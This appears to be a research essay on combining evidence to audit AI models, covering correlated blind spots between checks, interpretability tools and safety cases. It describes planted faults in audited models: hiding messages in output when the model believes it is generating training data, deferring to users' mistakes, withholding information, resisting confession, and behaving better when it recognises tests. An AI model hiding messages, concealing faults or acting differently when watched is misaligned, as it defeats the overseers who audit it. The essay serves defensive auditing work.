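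The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true, and Levins's models were all false by design. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) reports Levins's reply that biologists still rely on observation, both to choose what the models have in common and to test what follows from it. Weisberg adds that agreement gives scientists a reason to look for the shared structure that produces the result. They then have to check that the real system has it. Similarly, if two attribution methods both give an attention head a high score, a researcher has a better reason to test the head by deleting it, but the agreement doesn't replace that test.

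### Agreement from a shared mistake

Wimsatt's own warning comes from a dispute about whether natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had published twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all implied that it should rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and these shared mistakes had made the models seem to confirm one another.

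Experiments can share a mistake too. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s saw inside bacteria with both light and electron microscopes. Most biologists now think that the sample preparation produced it. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues had six kinds of evidence that DNA can pass on hereditary traits, but all six came from samples purified by the same method. Critics pointed out that as much as 5 per cent of a sample could have been undetected protein. Avery's conclusion was true, but the shared purification method made the agreement weaker evidence than it looked.

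Even findings from unrelated methods don't always add up to stronger evidence. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood.

| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Either clue alone raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. Together they lower it to 33 per cent, because few people from La Jolla fit both. A detective who knew only the effect of each clue alone would wrongly expect the two together to raise the chance.

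Complete independence is rare even in good science. Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggle in water and at first thought that the pollen was responsible. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, points out that Brown's later experiments shared most things with his first, including many possible sources of error. They were still valuable, because he found that inorganic particles moved too, which ruled out an explanation that depended on pollen. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the independence that one well-known defence of robustness requires is unattainable. It is more realistic to choose a second method that would expose a particular way the first could be wrong.

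### How much the overlap matters

Suppose that two checks each miss a share $p$ of faults. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

If each check misses 20 per cent of faults and the misses are independent, 4 per cent of faults get past both checks. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share triples to $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, or 12 per cent. The last column of the table shows how this changes the estimate of an overseer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance of a fault and then got two clean results, assuming that neither check raises false alarms.

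| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checks miss | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

Adding more checks may not help if they share a blind spot. Suppose two checks together miss 12 per cent of faults because neither can detect the same 11.1 per cent, and each misses a tenth of the rest at random. A third check with the same blind spot would reduce the misses only to 11.2 per cent, and more checks like it could never bring them below 11.1 per cent. A cruder check that misses half of all faults, but independently of the first two, would cut the misses from 12 per cent to 6.

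These figures also assume that the overseer acts on an alarm from any check, which increases false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound models, almost 10 per cent will get at least one flag. If she acts only when both checks flag a model, she will have fewer false alarms but miss more faults, 36 per cent of them if the misses are independent. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this trade-off when they required two checks to agree in their milder data filter.

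Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of problems could jointly miss anywhere from none to 20 per cent, so a cautious overseer should assume 20 per cent when nobody has measured how much their misses overlap.

### Which interpretability methods are likely to fail together?

Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings, one of them magnetised, to illustrate the limits of any one way of examining a model. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet distinguishes them. Likewise, several interpretability methods may add little to one another if none of them interacts with the model in a way that would reveal a fault.

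Methods that use the same sparse autoencoder can share errors. A researcher can list the autoencoder's active features, trace a circuit between them, or strengthen one and watch what the model does. If the autoencoder has no feature for the fault she is looking for, she may miss it with all three methods. A misleading feature label could also affect all three results.

Shared test prompts cause a similar problem. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent three tools for reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words), and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). All three used activations from 50 generic prompts. One planted fault made the model hide messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believed it was generating training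 data. If none of the 50 prompts brought out any trace of this, all three tools would miss it. The three most successful tools in the study each relied on a helper model to write inputs, so a topic the helper left out would be missing from all of them.

A model's account of its own behaviour may not be a separate source of evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. This suggests that such self-reports add no information from inside the model beyond what the behavioural evidence already provides.

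Testing with prompts and searching the training data are more likely to complement each other. A prompt test misses a fault if no prompt triggers it, and a data search misses it if the reader doesn't recognise the documents that caused it. Both can still miss the same fault, such as a bias the model picked up from number sequences. Nobody will notice the bias by reading the sequences, and prompt tests will miss it if they never touch on its subject.

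Training can also make different methods fail on the same models. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues found hardest to audit had learned their faults from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

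### Does adding methods help in practice?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations add anything to an ordinary transcript. They first collected odd behaviours from models that nobody had deliberately given a fault. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

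An AI agent then read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for either main target model, and this held for agents built on models from three companies.

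The agent did use the tools, but they misled it in some cases and helped it in others. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where changing the prompt affected the behaviour.

Researchers often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses, so Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired prompts translated into English with the original Russian answers. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

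This is good evidence that an extra tool doesn't automatically add information, but the study didn't test whether the tools help find hidden faults. Similar tools have helped in auditing games, where narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. In Karvonen's cases, the cause was already in the prompt. The agent could only read activations, because changing them would have nearly amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The agent also used the tools one at a time, so the study can't show how well they would work together.

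One AuditBench result favours using several methods, though not in the same run. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester, in addition to chat. This lowered the agent's overall success rate but changed which faults it found. With the summaries, it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without.

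We can use these figures to estimate what two separate runs would achieve if their failures were independent and either could find the fault.

| Two separate runs | Deferring to users | Protecting animals |
|---|---|---|
| Both by chat alone | 46% | over 99% |
| Both with Petri summaries | 87% | 82% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% |

An auditor who doesn't know which fault she is looking for has good reason to choose one of each method, because this pair does fairly well on both faults. The estimates are probably too high, since some versions of a model are harder to audit by either method.

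Giving the agent the summaries within a single run worked less well because the agent then investigated less on its own. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in chat-only runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to check ideas from them. Human auditors could make the same mistake, so a team that is supposed to provide independent evidence should finish its search before it sees anyone else's results.

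A direct comparison would require the same investigators to look for the same faults with behavioural, internal and data-based methods, first separately and then together. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent chat plus one other tool at a time, and it couldn't read the training data. The 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues came closer but had only four teams. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, and the one that failed had neither.

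Anthropic's investigation of reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview doesn't settle the question either, because the search of the training data made up for a failure of the feature studies instead of confirming their result.

### Joining evidence in a safety case

Engineers in other industries have long combined evidence from specialists who don't share a theory. They often do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require one for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. A metallurgist's report on a pipe and a psychologist's study of tired operators can support different steps of the same argument, although neither specialist could explain the other's results.

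A company could make such a case for a customer-service assistant that might repeat passwords. Suppose it wants to show that at most 1 conversation in 100,000 leads to a leak. It might argue as follows:

1. The model tries to repeat a password in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 test conversations in which it never did.
2. A filter on the output stops at least 99 per cent of such attempts. The evidence is a test with thousands of invented leaks.
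3. The model doesn't behave better in tests than in real use. The evidence comes from suppressing its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from a sample of real conversations.
4. The model's own leaks are no harder to stop than the invented ones. The evidence is a search of the fine-tuning data for disguised passwords, such as ones spelled out letter by letter.

If all four steps hold, the rate is at most $\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{100}$, or 1 in 100,000. With a million conversations a day, that still allows ten daily leaks, which the overseer may well find unacceptable.

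The studies of activations and training data support assumptions that the company needs in order to trust its behavioural tests and multiply the two rates, but they don't explain how the model repeats passwords. The company can complete the argument without tracing an attention head to a document. But if the data search turned up many disguised passwords, step 4 would fail and the company could no longer multiply the rates, even if every test result was correct.

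A safety case can also look thorough but omit the danger that matters. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. Someone who didn't write the argument should therefore try to refute it, looking especially for faults that none of its steps cover.

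### What the specialists have to agree on

The contributors to a safety case can keep their own theories, but they have to be studying the same behaviour, which is harder than it sounds. One model in AuditBench became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this accurately, but the agent mistook it for flattery and missed the fault. Joshi and colleagues note that even "feature", "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart.

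The evidence must also concern the same version of the model. An internal study of last month's version and a behavioural test of this month's don't confirm each other unless someone has shown that the relevant behaviour and mechanism haven't changed.

Each contributor has to state what their search covered. Testers can list the languages, topics and conversation lengths they tried, and researchers who study components can list the layers and features they examined. These two kinds of coverage have no common unit, so even if testers tried half of all topics and researchers examined half of all features, no one could calculate what share of the possible faults they covered together. The overseer can still use both statements to look for faults that both searches would have missed.

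Finally, she needs to know how often each method misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Researchers can measure this on models with known faults, but the results may not apply to other kinds of fault. Tools that did well on planted faults gave Karvonen's agent no advantage with natural behaviour, so researchers should describe the faults they used to measure an error rate.

Multiplying error rates also requires knowing how often the methods miss the same faults. The five standards that Barez and colleagues propose don't measure this, because they score one explanation at a time. Researchers could measure it by running two methods on the same faulty models and counting the faults that both miss. If each method misses 20 of 100 faults and they share 12 of those misses, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Sheshadri and colleagues have already run all their tools on the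 same models and published the results for each one, so others could use those results to roughly estimate which tools tend to miss the same planted faults.
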